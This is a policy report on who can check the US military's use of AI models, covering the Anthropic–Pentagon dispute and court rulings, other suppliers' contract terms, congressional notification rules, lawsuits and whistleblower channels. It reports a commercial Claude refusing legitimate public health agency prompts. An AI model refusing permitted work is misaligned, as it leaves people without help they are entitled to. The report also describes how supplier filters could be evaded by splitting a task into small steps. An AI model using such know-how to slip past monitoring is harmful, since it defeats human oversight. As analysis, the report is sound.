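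The centre has turned to AI to do more with fewer people. In an Army exercise, its prototype assistant cut the time to produce a civilian assessment by 97%. One official said a related tool inside Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection". Both tools could be valuable, especially if they show planners a school's website before a strike. But the 97% figure measures speed, and the assistant would repeat any mistake in the data it drew on.

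### Judging a record that is partly secret

The table shows how long insiders and the public took to learn of each fault.

| Fault | Insiders recognised it | The public learned of it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA searches with unapproved phone numbers | After more than two and a half years | After about seven years | The government declassified court papers after Snowden's leak |
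| CIA threats with a gun and a drill | Within weeks | After more than six years | A lawsuit, and leaks shortly before the release |
| Civilian deaths in Kabul | Within hours | After one day | Relatives spoke to reporters |
| Strike on the school in Minab | Within a week | After five days | Officials spoke to reporters |

Internal supervision worked best when reviewers had a specific rule to apply and did not belong to the unit that had made the mistake. Justice Department lawyers could compare the NSA's list with a court order, and Helgerson could compare interrogations with written legal advice. Both also had somewhere to send their findings. The analysts who recognised the Kabul mistake, however, had to report it through the command that had ordered the strike.

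Outside scrutiny mattered most when people inside the government already knew the facts. The New York Times investigation forced the Defense Department to correct its account of the Kabul drone strike, and Snowden's leak started a public debate over whether the phone records programme was legal. A supervisor inside the programme could hardly have started that debate, because the president, the Justice Department and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had all approved the collection.

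These cases are not a fair sample, because they became famous when something went badly wrong and the public found out. Defenders of internal supervision point out that when an inspector stops a bad programme, the evidence usually stays classified. If a tester at the NGA found last year that a model confused greenhouses with missile shelters and had it withdrawn, nobody outside would know.

The public record can also make internal supervision look better than it is, because faults that nobody finds are missing from it too. Suppose a secret programme has 100 serious faults. In one case, insiders catch and fix 90, reporters expose 5 and nobody notices the other 5. In another, insiders catch and fix 10, reporters expose 5 and nobody notices the other 85. The public sees the same five scandals in both cases, so people cannot tell from the scandals alone which case is closer to the truth.

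The NSA's 2012 audit is better evidence than a collection of scandals because it listed every incident that staff had recorded, trivial or serious. It shows that the agency routinely caught its own errors, which supports defenders of internal supervision, but it leaves out any errors that staff missed.

Estimating how many errors internal reviews miss requires checking a sample of cases, whether or not anybody has complained. For The New York Times Magazine in 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes in northern Iraq, on the ground and with the military's own data. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. Their sample came from three areas and may not represent the whole campaign, but a gap that large is hard to explain by chance.

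Visiting strike sites would not let reporters check most of what a language model does on a classified network. A mistaken summary or a badly ranked target leaves no site to visit unless it leads to a strike, and even then a visitor could establish who died but not what the software had recommended. Only someone with access to the logs could sample the model's outputs.

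## Can the companies that supply the models act as a check?

The company that trains a model has seen it fail in more ways than most users have, and can refuse to sell it. But on a classified network, the company usually can't see what people ask the model or what it answers. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the military's use of Claude, and the department cut the company off and declared it a security risk.

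### What a supplier controls, and how much survives on a classified network

Usage terms are a customer's promises about what it will not do with a model. On a public service, the supplier can scan requests for violations and close accounts, but on a classified network it can do neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic's limits on the department were "purely contractual". The company could not enforce them technically or see the department's prompts. It also reached many military users through Palantir, so it often had no direct contact with the people its terms were meant to limit.

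Refusals that a company trains into a model are harder to lose, because they are part of the model and need no connection to the supplier. But a model can evaluate only the request it receives. It might refuse to identify everyone at a protest yet match two lists of phone numbers, which could produce the same names. Trained refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. The department used a different version, Claude Gov, which was made for national security work.

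Many suppliers also run filters, separate programs that scan requests and answers. Anthropic's commercial filters can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. The filter on Claude Gov only gave each prompt a risk score. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The scores could still be useful to an inspector general with access to the network.

A supplier's control over updates is a slow check. Once Claude is on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, the company must train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. A supplier therefore can't stop an operation that is using the current model, but it can withhold the next one, which gives it some leverage over a department that wants new models within 30 days of their release.

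Company engineers with security clearances can work on the classified network and may see things that the company's filters and contracts miss. But they see only the programmes they are admitted to, and the department can withdraw their access. An engineer who noticed a forbidden use could report it to the unit's lawyers or the inspector general, but might break the law by describing it to a manager at the company who has no clearance.

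### From a contract to an ultimatum

The department accepted Anthropic's limits at first. While they were in force, it gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 contract. By January 2026, the usage policy for the department's work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

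The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the law had not kept up with AI surveillance. A supplier has special expertise on the first point, but the second is mainly a judgment about law and politics, on which an AI company has no more authority than anyone else.

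Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Even so, the department had good reason to object, because officers under attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude through Palantir, according to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety*. Anthropic could not have learned this by looking at the department's prompts. A senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked someone at Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic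 denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

The court record does not show clearly what the executive was worried about. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Michael still cited the episode as one reason he considered the company a risk. Asking a partner a question is about the mildest check a supplier can make, and other suppliers now know that the department may hold such a question against them.

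Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for companies linked to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both essential and a danger to national security.

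Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that wider ban. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

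### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The older law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin held that this means covert sabotage, not an open disagreement about contract terms. By the August ruling, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had secret access to Claude on the department's systems, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

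The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers manipulation by "any person". Challenges under it go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

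The majority treated Anthropic's influence over its own product as the risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". They noted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

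Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law applied only to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and that Congress had not meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts' descriptions of the technology can also both be true, since Anthropic can't change a model on the department's network but does decide how to train the next one. Lin pointed out that the department decides when to install a new model and tests it first, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

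The government answered that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model in advance. No test catches everything, so a buyer can reasonably consider how much it trusts the seller. But if testers can't find a deliberate change, they will also have trouble finding an accidental fault, which even a trusted supplier can introduce. The argument that helped the department in court therefore weakens its claim that its own checks are enough.

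Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

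### What OpenAI, Google and the others accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. Google reached an agreement in late April. The table compares the published or reported terms.

| | Anthropic, until February 2026 | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
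|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses that the company's policy allows | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance | No mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, as a statement of intent |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires human control | None without appropriate human oversight, as a statement of intent |
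| Filters | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | OpenAI runs and updates them | Google must help to adjust them on request |
| Supplier's view of use | No direct view | Some, through cleared staff and filters | Unclear |

OpenAI argues that its technical controls make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters and keeps engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved. It says this will let it "independently verify" that the department stays within the limits. That would be an improvement on Claude Gov, whose risk scores Anthropic could not read. But OpenAI has not said how many requests its cleared staff can see, or what they may tell colleagues outside the network.

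The company also says that a cloud model cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model installed on the weapon. This is a good argument about drones that have to fly without a data link, but a drone with a link could take instructions from a model in a distant data centre. A cloud model could also rank targets for officers to approve, which OpenAI's published limits do not prohibit.

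OpenAI's amendment of 2 March added a promise that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. This rules out some of the most sensitive uses for now, but OpenAI could sign such an agreement without the public knowing its terms. It is also unclear whether the May agreement for classified networks changed the earlier one.

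Google seems to have kept less control. Its contract is classified, but according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, it gives the company no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract's reported language on surveillance and weapons states only what the parties intend, which is weaker than a ban. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety settings and filters, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson called the company's arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

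Nearly 600 Google employees had signed a letter urging the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military AI work. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Google confirmed the deal a day later. In 2018, a similar protest, in which several employees resigned, persuaded Google not to renew its work on Project Maven (Fortune, 2026). Employees can therefore influence a supplier, but only while its managers care more about keeping them than about winning the contract.

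Google still refuses some military work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. A company can judge a project like that before joining because it knows what the product is for. It has much less information to judge by when it sells a general-purpose model for use in secret tasks.

The public knows far less about the other six companies in the May agreements. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that all six accepted "lawful operational use". Some may have negotiated further limits, but outsiders cannot check.

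### Who would notice a breach?

Suppose a military unit uses OpenAI's model to track a group of American activists through purchased location data. Doing this deliberately would break the March amendment. The analyst would know about it, and the unit's lawyer might too. A filter might flag the requests if OpenAI had designed it to recognise them, and a cleared OpenAI employee might then see the alert. If the analyst split the work into small steps, such as cleaning a table or matching two addresses, the filter could easily miss the tracking.

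Google might never find out if the department misused its model. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Google cannot see how the department uses its AI on a classified network. He called the agreement's guardrails "public relations language, not operational controls". Krell is an outside specialist, and the unpublished contract may give Google more information than he assumes. But Google has agreed to adjust its filters at the department's request, so it would have difficulty using them to catch misuse by the department.

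Both companies would probably have to rely on an insider or a journalist to report a breach. Even then, the company and the government might disagree about whether a breach had occurred. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Live Science that "whole armies of lawyers" are trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". The evidence would also be classified, so the company might have to argue about conduct that its lawyers could not examine.

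Suppliers' remedies are also limited. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. In Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says a company could at most cancel its service and sue for damages; it could not make the government keep its promise. Cancelling would have an immediate effect only if the supplier ran the model itself or the department removed its copy.

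Technical controls are easier to enforce, because a filter can block a request without anyone having to prove a breach. But the appeals ruling makes them legally dangerous for the supplier. The majority held that a supplier's power to manipulate a product and so "deny" its function can be a supply-chain risk, whatever the motive. A future Secretary could try to apply that reasoning to a filter that blocks a lawful request, even if the contract gives the supplier full discretion over its filters. No court has decided such a case, but OpenAI could reply that the department had agreed to the arrangement, whereas Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential.

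### Should a private company be able to refuse?

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that they know where their models fail. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. But a supplier may never see how its model performs on a classified task, so suppliers and the department's testers need each other's information.

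Refusal can also delay the government's work, as the removal of Claude did. The dispute made a secret negotiation public. Three days after Hegseth announced the designation, the department accepted OpenAI's more explicit wording on surveillance. The public argument probably made that concession more likely, although OpenAI had its own reasons to ask for it.

The objection is that nobody elected these companies. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, says a company may decline the government's business but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). This is a strong argument against companies approving operations by telephone. It is weaker against a limit the department accepted by contract, since the department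 could have bought another model. Lin partly agrees with Thayer, as she also held that the department may choose whichever supplier it likes.

Companies also have commercial reasons to give way. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of its contract with the department. The company refused anyway, but its rivals saw what refusing could cost, and they gained from the refusal because the department needed a replacement. One company's limit will not stop a use if another company will supply a similar model without it.

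Even a supplier that holds firm enforces only the limits it has chosen. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic's two limits also did not rule out the target lists that Claude reportedly helped to produce for the war with Iran, provided people approved the strikes. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control told Live Science that such systems automate "the targeting element" even if they fall outside a strict definition of autonomous weapons. Anthropic, the strictest supplier, therefore left the same gap as Directive 3000.09.

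*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) approaches the problem from the government's side. It argues that a supplier can influence military decisions, even without bad intent, by training refusals into a model, changing it in an update or threatening to withdraw it. Over time, staff may also adapt their habits to what the model does well. The paper proposes that the government make models replaceable by owning the software that assigns tasks, applies restrictions, keeps logs and requires human approval. Any company's model could then be plugged into that software.

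The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu did not test it. It would make a supplier's refusal matter less, because the department could switch to another model much faster than it replaced Claude. But it would also remove a common excuse for keeping a faulty model in use, because a commander or tester could withdraw the model without stopping the work that depended on it.

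## What can Congress, courts, whistleblowers and the press still check?

Unlike a supplier, Congress can demand classified information from the department and refuse to fund a system. Judges, whistleblowers and reporters can also check parts of a secret programme, but judges and reporters usually need someone inside the government to reveal that there is something to examine.

### Who in Congress may know

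Election makes members of Congress eligible to see secrets without a security clearance, but their staff need one. The need-to-know rule still limits what members see, and in practice their access depends on their committee seats. The Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both houses, known together as the defence committees, oversee the military. The two intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, including those inside the Department of Defense. Most of the 535 members sit on none of these six committees.

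Section 119 of *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code governs what Congress learns about special access programmes. The Defense Department may not start one until it has notified the defence committees and 30 days have passed. The section also calls for a yearly report on each programme's purpose, milestones and costs, and another justifying each new programme.

The Secretary can leave details out of these reports, case by case, if including them would harm national security. He must then give the details to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee and of the two defence appropriations subcommittees. At most 12 people receive the details, and they generally cannot discuss them with their colleagues.

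According to a note in the Code, the duty to send the two yearly reports ended in December 2021. The note does not mention the 30-day wait, which seems to remain in force. It is unclear whether the department still sends the reports or something similar.

The department also runs secret programmes under a separate system called "alternative compensatory control measures", which has similar waiver rules. Congress has some protection against losing access to either kind. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*, neither the Secretary nor the director of national intelligence may bar the defence committees from classified programmes they already had access to when the fiscal year 2022 defence act became law.

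Section 119, which Congress wrote in 1987, requires reports on budgets and schedules. The reports need not cover which software a programme uses or how often that software is wrong. If a secret targeting programme replaced its old software with a language model, the replacement would probably not count as a new programme, so the 30-day wait would not apply. The committees might see only a change in spending.

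### One cyberattack, several audiences

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign port's computers, finds the software that controls the cranes and shuts the cranes down, without a person approving each step. Which members of Congress hear about it, and when, depends on the legal authority behind the operation. Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers intelligence, including covert action, in which the government intends to hide its role.

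| Legal basis of the operation | Who must hear of it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Military operation outside open hostilities, with a medium or high risk of side effects, detection or retaliation | Defence committees | In writing within 48 hours afterwards, then at a quarterly briefing |
| Military operation in an acknowledged war | Defence committees | At a quarterly briefing, or within 48 hours if the agent counts as an approved cyber weapon |
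| Covert action | Intelligence committees | Normally before it starts |
| Covert action in "extraordinary circumstances" | Eight senior members | Normally before it starts; after 180 days, the president must inform the rest of the intelligence committees or explain why not |
| Spying only, if the agent copies files and leaves the cranes alone | Intelligence committees | Within 14 days of the agency's decision that the activity is significant enough to report |

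The eight senior members, often called the Gang of Eight, are the party leaders in both houses and the leaders of the intelligence committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) sets out the rules for intelligence, and the U.S. Code sets out those for military cyber operations.

The executive branch makes most of the judgments that decide which row applies. The department estimates the risk of a military operation, so an optimistic estimate could delay notification from two days to three months. Risk is especially hard to estimate when an AI agent chooses its own steps. An intelligence agency likewise decides which of its activities are significant. The Congressional Research Service's list of reportable activities includes collection techniques that depart significantly from earlier ones, and an agent that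 picks its own spying targets could well be one.

The U.S. Code requires three senior offices, including US Cyber Command, to brief Congress each quarter on all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations of the previous quarter. The briefings cover each command's operations, legal issues, the main difficulties and the readiness of the cyber forces. The offices need not identify the operations that AI carried out, although members can ask. Every quarter, the Secretary must also send the defence committees the combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons. Congress therefore regularly hears about legal reviews of some software that attacks computers, but no similar duty covers software that recommends buildings to bomb.

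Malik, Nayak and colleagues argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) that this division leaves no committee with a record of each AI deployment. They overlook the 48-hour notice for sensitive cyber operations, which makes the gap smaller than they describe, but their point holds for less risky ones. The United States does better in their comparison of six democracies. They read the law as allowing only the American intelligence committees to receive notice of a particular operation as it begins, and only if it is a covert action. The laws that give British and Australian committees access to secrets largely exclude current operations.

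### What lawmakers heard about the Maduro raid

The January 2026 capture of Nicolás Maduro shows how these rules work for an operation that reportedly used Claude. Congress received no advance notice. According to PolitiFact, President Trump said the administration was worried about leaks, but presidents usually tell at least the Gang of Eight. President Obama's administration had briefed the eight on events leading up to the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Maduro raid was a "trigger-based mission" that did not allow advance notice (Scripps News' *Democrats slam Trump for not notifying Congress before Maduro raid*).

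Two days after the raid, Rubio, Hegseth and other officials briefed the party leaders and the heads of the armed services, foreign affairs and intelligence committees. Roll Call's *Classified Venezuela briefings precede likely war powers vote* (2026) reported that they did not invite the leaders of the Judiciary committees. Yet the administration defended the raid legally as an arrest. According to the House Republican Policy Committee, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the raid fell short of war and that the president has inherent power to order arrests abroad.

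The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee both protested their committee's exclusion from the administration's briefing on the raid. They pointed out that the administration had called the raid a law enforcement operation carried out at the Justice Department's request (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley-Durbin Statement on Judiciary Committee’s Exclusion from Administration’s Briefing*). But the administration chose whom to brief as though the raid were a military operation. All senators and representatives got a closed briefing on 7 January, according to Michigan Public's *Rubio and Hegseth brief lawmakers on 'threefold process' for Venezuela* (2026).

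Title 10 also requires written notice to the defence committees within 48 hours of a military operation to capture a specific person. The administration called the raid an arrest, but if the rule still applied, the notice was due by 5 January. The statute does not require the notice to name the software that planners used, so the department could have complied without mentioning Claude. It is unclear whether any briefer mentioned Claude before The Wall Street Journal did in February.

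### What the defence act for fiscal 2026 added

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the act for fiscal year 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), singles out three that could help Congress supervise the department.

Section 1061 partly closes a gap in reporting on autonomous weapons. When the deputy secretary waives the senior review under Directive 3000.09, the department must now tell the defence committees within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though the department may add a classified annex, and it must describe the weapon and give the reason for the waiver and its expected length. An earlier act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons, including those with waivers. Section 1061 doesn't require a second notice when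 a waiver runs longer than expected, so an emergency waiver meant to be short could become permanent without one.

Section 1533 concerns AI models more broadly, including those that only give advice. A team under the CDAO must develop a standard method for assessing the department's models, covering their performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress let the department decide what a model must achieve to pass. The team must finish the method by June 2027, and the department must assess its "major" systems by January 2028. Suppliers will probably have replaced many of today's models by then.

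A system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. GenAI.mil, with 1.7 million users, qualifies, but a model that 40 analysts use to choose targets in a special access programme does not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that such exclusions may cover some of the most powerful systems, and suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess them.

Under section 1535, a steering committee must prepare a policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Both already help decide which autonomous weapons go ahead, so the committee gives the subject senior attention but has little independence. It has no budget or staff of its own and needs to meet only once every three months.

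The public record shows little about whether the department has met its deadlines.

| Duty under the act | Deadline | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the steering committee | 1 April 2026 | None by 30 June 2026 |
| Set up the model assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Unclear |
| Update Congress on security rules for AI suppliers | 16 June 2026 | Unclear |
| Send Congress the steering committee's report | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
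| Finish the assessment method | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assess major AI systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

The department may have met the deadlines despite the lack of evidence. It did not have to announce the steering committee, even to Congress, and Republican senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on it. Congress required more disclosure about the assessment team. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone, so their members should know if the work is late.

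### Money, hearings and subpoenas

Reporting duties work only if Congress acts when a report is late or alarming. Its strongest tool is its control of spending. It can cut a programme's budget or forbid spending on a particular use, as long as the president signs the bill or two thirds of each house override his veto. It can also withhold a smaller sum until the executive branch hands over information. The defence act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on alleged drug boats. Congress could likewise withhold money until it receives a model's error rates.

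Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, but the majority party normally controls both. After the Maduro raid, Senator Bennet's office (2026) published a letter from senators urging four committees to hold immediate public hearings. The signatories could not order the hearings themselves, and Elizabeth Warren could similarly only request the full text of the department's eight AI agreements.

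Democrats will gain the power to call hearings and issue subpoenas when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, is seeking to become its chairman again (Sampson, 2026, *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*). He promised more public testimony from senior officials and wants to bring back a subcommittee for investigations. His list of subjects (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026, *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress*) does not mention AI, but it includes the war with Iran and contracts with private companies. A serious inquiry into either would soon lead to the Maven Smart System and the firms that supply it.

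A committee could subpoena the eight agreements from the companies, which are less able than the department to resist. Evidence of how the military uses the models would have to come from the department, which holds the logs.

The House or Senate can hold an official who refuses a subpoena in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it rarely prosecutes an official who acted on the president's orders. Congress can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, under a new president. The Defense Department might stop using a targeting model before a similar lawsuit over it ended.

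Members of Congress who learn of a problem may be unable to describe it publicly. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He meant the bulk collection of phone records but could not say so without revealing a secret. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in a debate, but their colleagues can remove them from a committee for disclosing classified information. Two years later, the public learned from Edward Snowden what Wyden had meant.

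### Reports to Congress that AI helps to write

Congress depends heavily on information that the department selects and writes. Congress's auditors at GAO can check some of it, including classified lists of AI projects, but much of the rest comes from officials whose work is under review. The department now uses AI to prepare some of that material.

Emil Michael said staff could load the relevant papers into a model and have it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). Jacob Glassman, another department official, said a short-staffed team that used GenAI.mil for a report told him it was their best in five years.

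Faster drafting could help Congress, since an accurate report is more useful on time than a year late. Congress required 500 reports from the department in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, which may be too many. One of the draft defence acts for fiscal 2027 would drop roughly 40 reporting requirements, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

Neither Michael nor Glassman is quoted on how anyone checks the drafts, and the department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. Someone who spends 200 hours on a report has to read the underlying papers and can answer questions about them. A reviewer with five hours may have time to check the figures against their sources but will struggle to notice what the model left out. If a test report describes nine successful trials in clear weather and one failure in fog, a summary that says only that the system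 "performed well in testing" would mislead the committee without stating anything false.

The department could have the model link each claim to a page in a source document and someone who knows the programme check a sample of the claims. Before checking them, that person should also read some of the sources and list what the report ought to contain, because checking links won't uncover omissions. If the department kept these records, committee staff with clearances could repeat the check.

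The official who signs the report remains responsible for it, which is a safeguard against careless work. But the criminal law on false statements covers people who knowingly mislead Congress, so an official who signs a false figure that a model generated, believing it to be true, has not committed that crime.

### Why lawsuits rarely reach a secret programme

A person who wants a federal court to examine a programme must have "standing", which means showing that the programme has caused, or is about to cause, them a concrete injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that the government was probably intercepting their calls to foreigners under Section 702. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue, because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". People whom a language model had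 secretly profiled from purchased data would have the same difficulty.

A leak can give plaintiffs the proof they otherwise lack. The American Civil Liberties Union's challenge to the phone records programme, which succeeded in 2015, could go ahead because Snowden had revealed a court order to Verizon and the group was a Verizon customer.

Even plaintiffs with standing may be unable to use evidence they need. Under the state-secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would harm national security. If the case cannot continue without that evidence, the judge dismisses it.

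The state secrets privilege rests on *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three women sued after their husbands died in the 1948 crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret electronic equipment. The Air Force refused to produce its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described an engine fire and missing heat shields but contained little about the secret equipment. In 2005, an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that even such details might have been useful to an enemy at the time.

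A family suing over an AI-assisted strike could lose access to the model's logs and test results in the same way. The government might have a good reason to withhold them, but the same privilege could also hide negligence, and a judge cannot tell which is the case without examining the evidence.

Judges also leave many military decisions to the president. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected their case because judging it would have meant second-guessing the president's choice of a foreign target. The same reasoning would probably apply if an AI model had proposed the target. This deference has a sensible basis, since judges have little military expertise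 and often see only part of the intelligence, but it means that a judge may never review even a badly mistaken target.

Courts can examine more when the dispute is not about the choice of target. Anthropic had standing because the department had openly punished it, and the lawsuit made public the two sides' emails and how the filter on Claude Gov worked. Criminal defendants can also demand relevant evidence. If the government used a model to identify a suspect in the United States, the judge could review secret material privately and order prosecutors to provide a summary. Prosecutors who refused might have to drop the charge.

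Maduro's criminal case in New York is less likely to reveal anything about AI. The Supreme Court has long allowed trials to go ahead even when agents seized the defendant abroad, so a judge may see no reason to examine how the military found Maduro.

### Whistleblowers and the offices that receive their complaints

An analyst who uses a targeting model every day may know more about its mistakes than any judge or member of Congress. Several laws protect people who report such problems, but most official channels lead to an inspector general.

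Members of the armed forces may contact an inspector general or a member of Congress, and the law forbids their superiors from punishing them for it. The inspector general's office investigates complaints of retaliation, including those from employees of most defence contractors. An engineer at one of these contractors could therefore report misuse of a model to the office, provided the report went through channels approved for classified information.

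A 1998 law gives staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies a separate way to report an "urgent concern", such as a serious breach of law in an intelligence activity or a false statement to Congress about one. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

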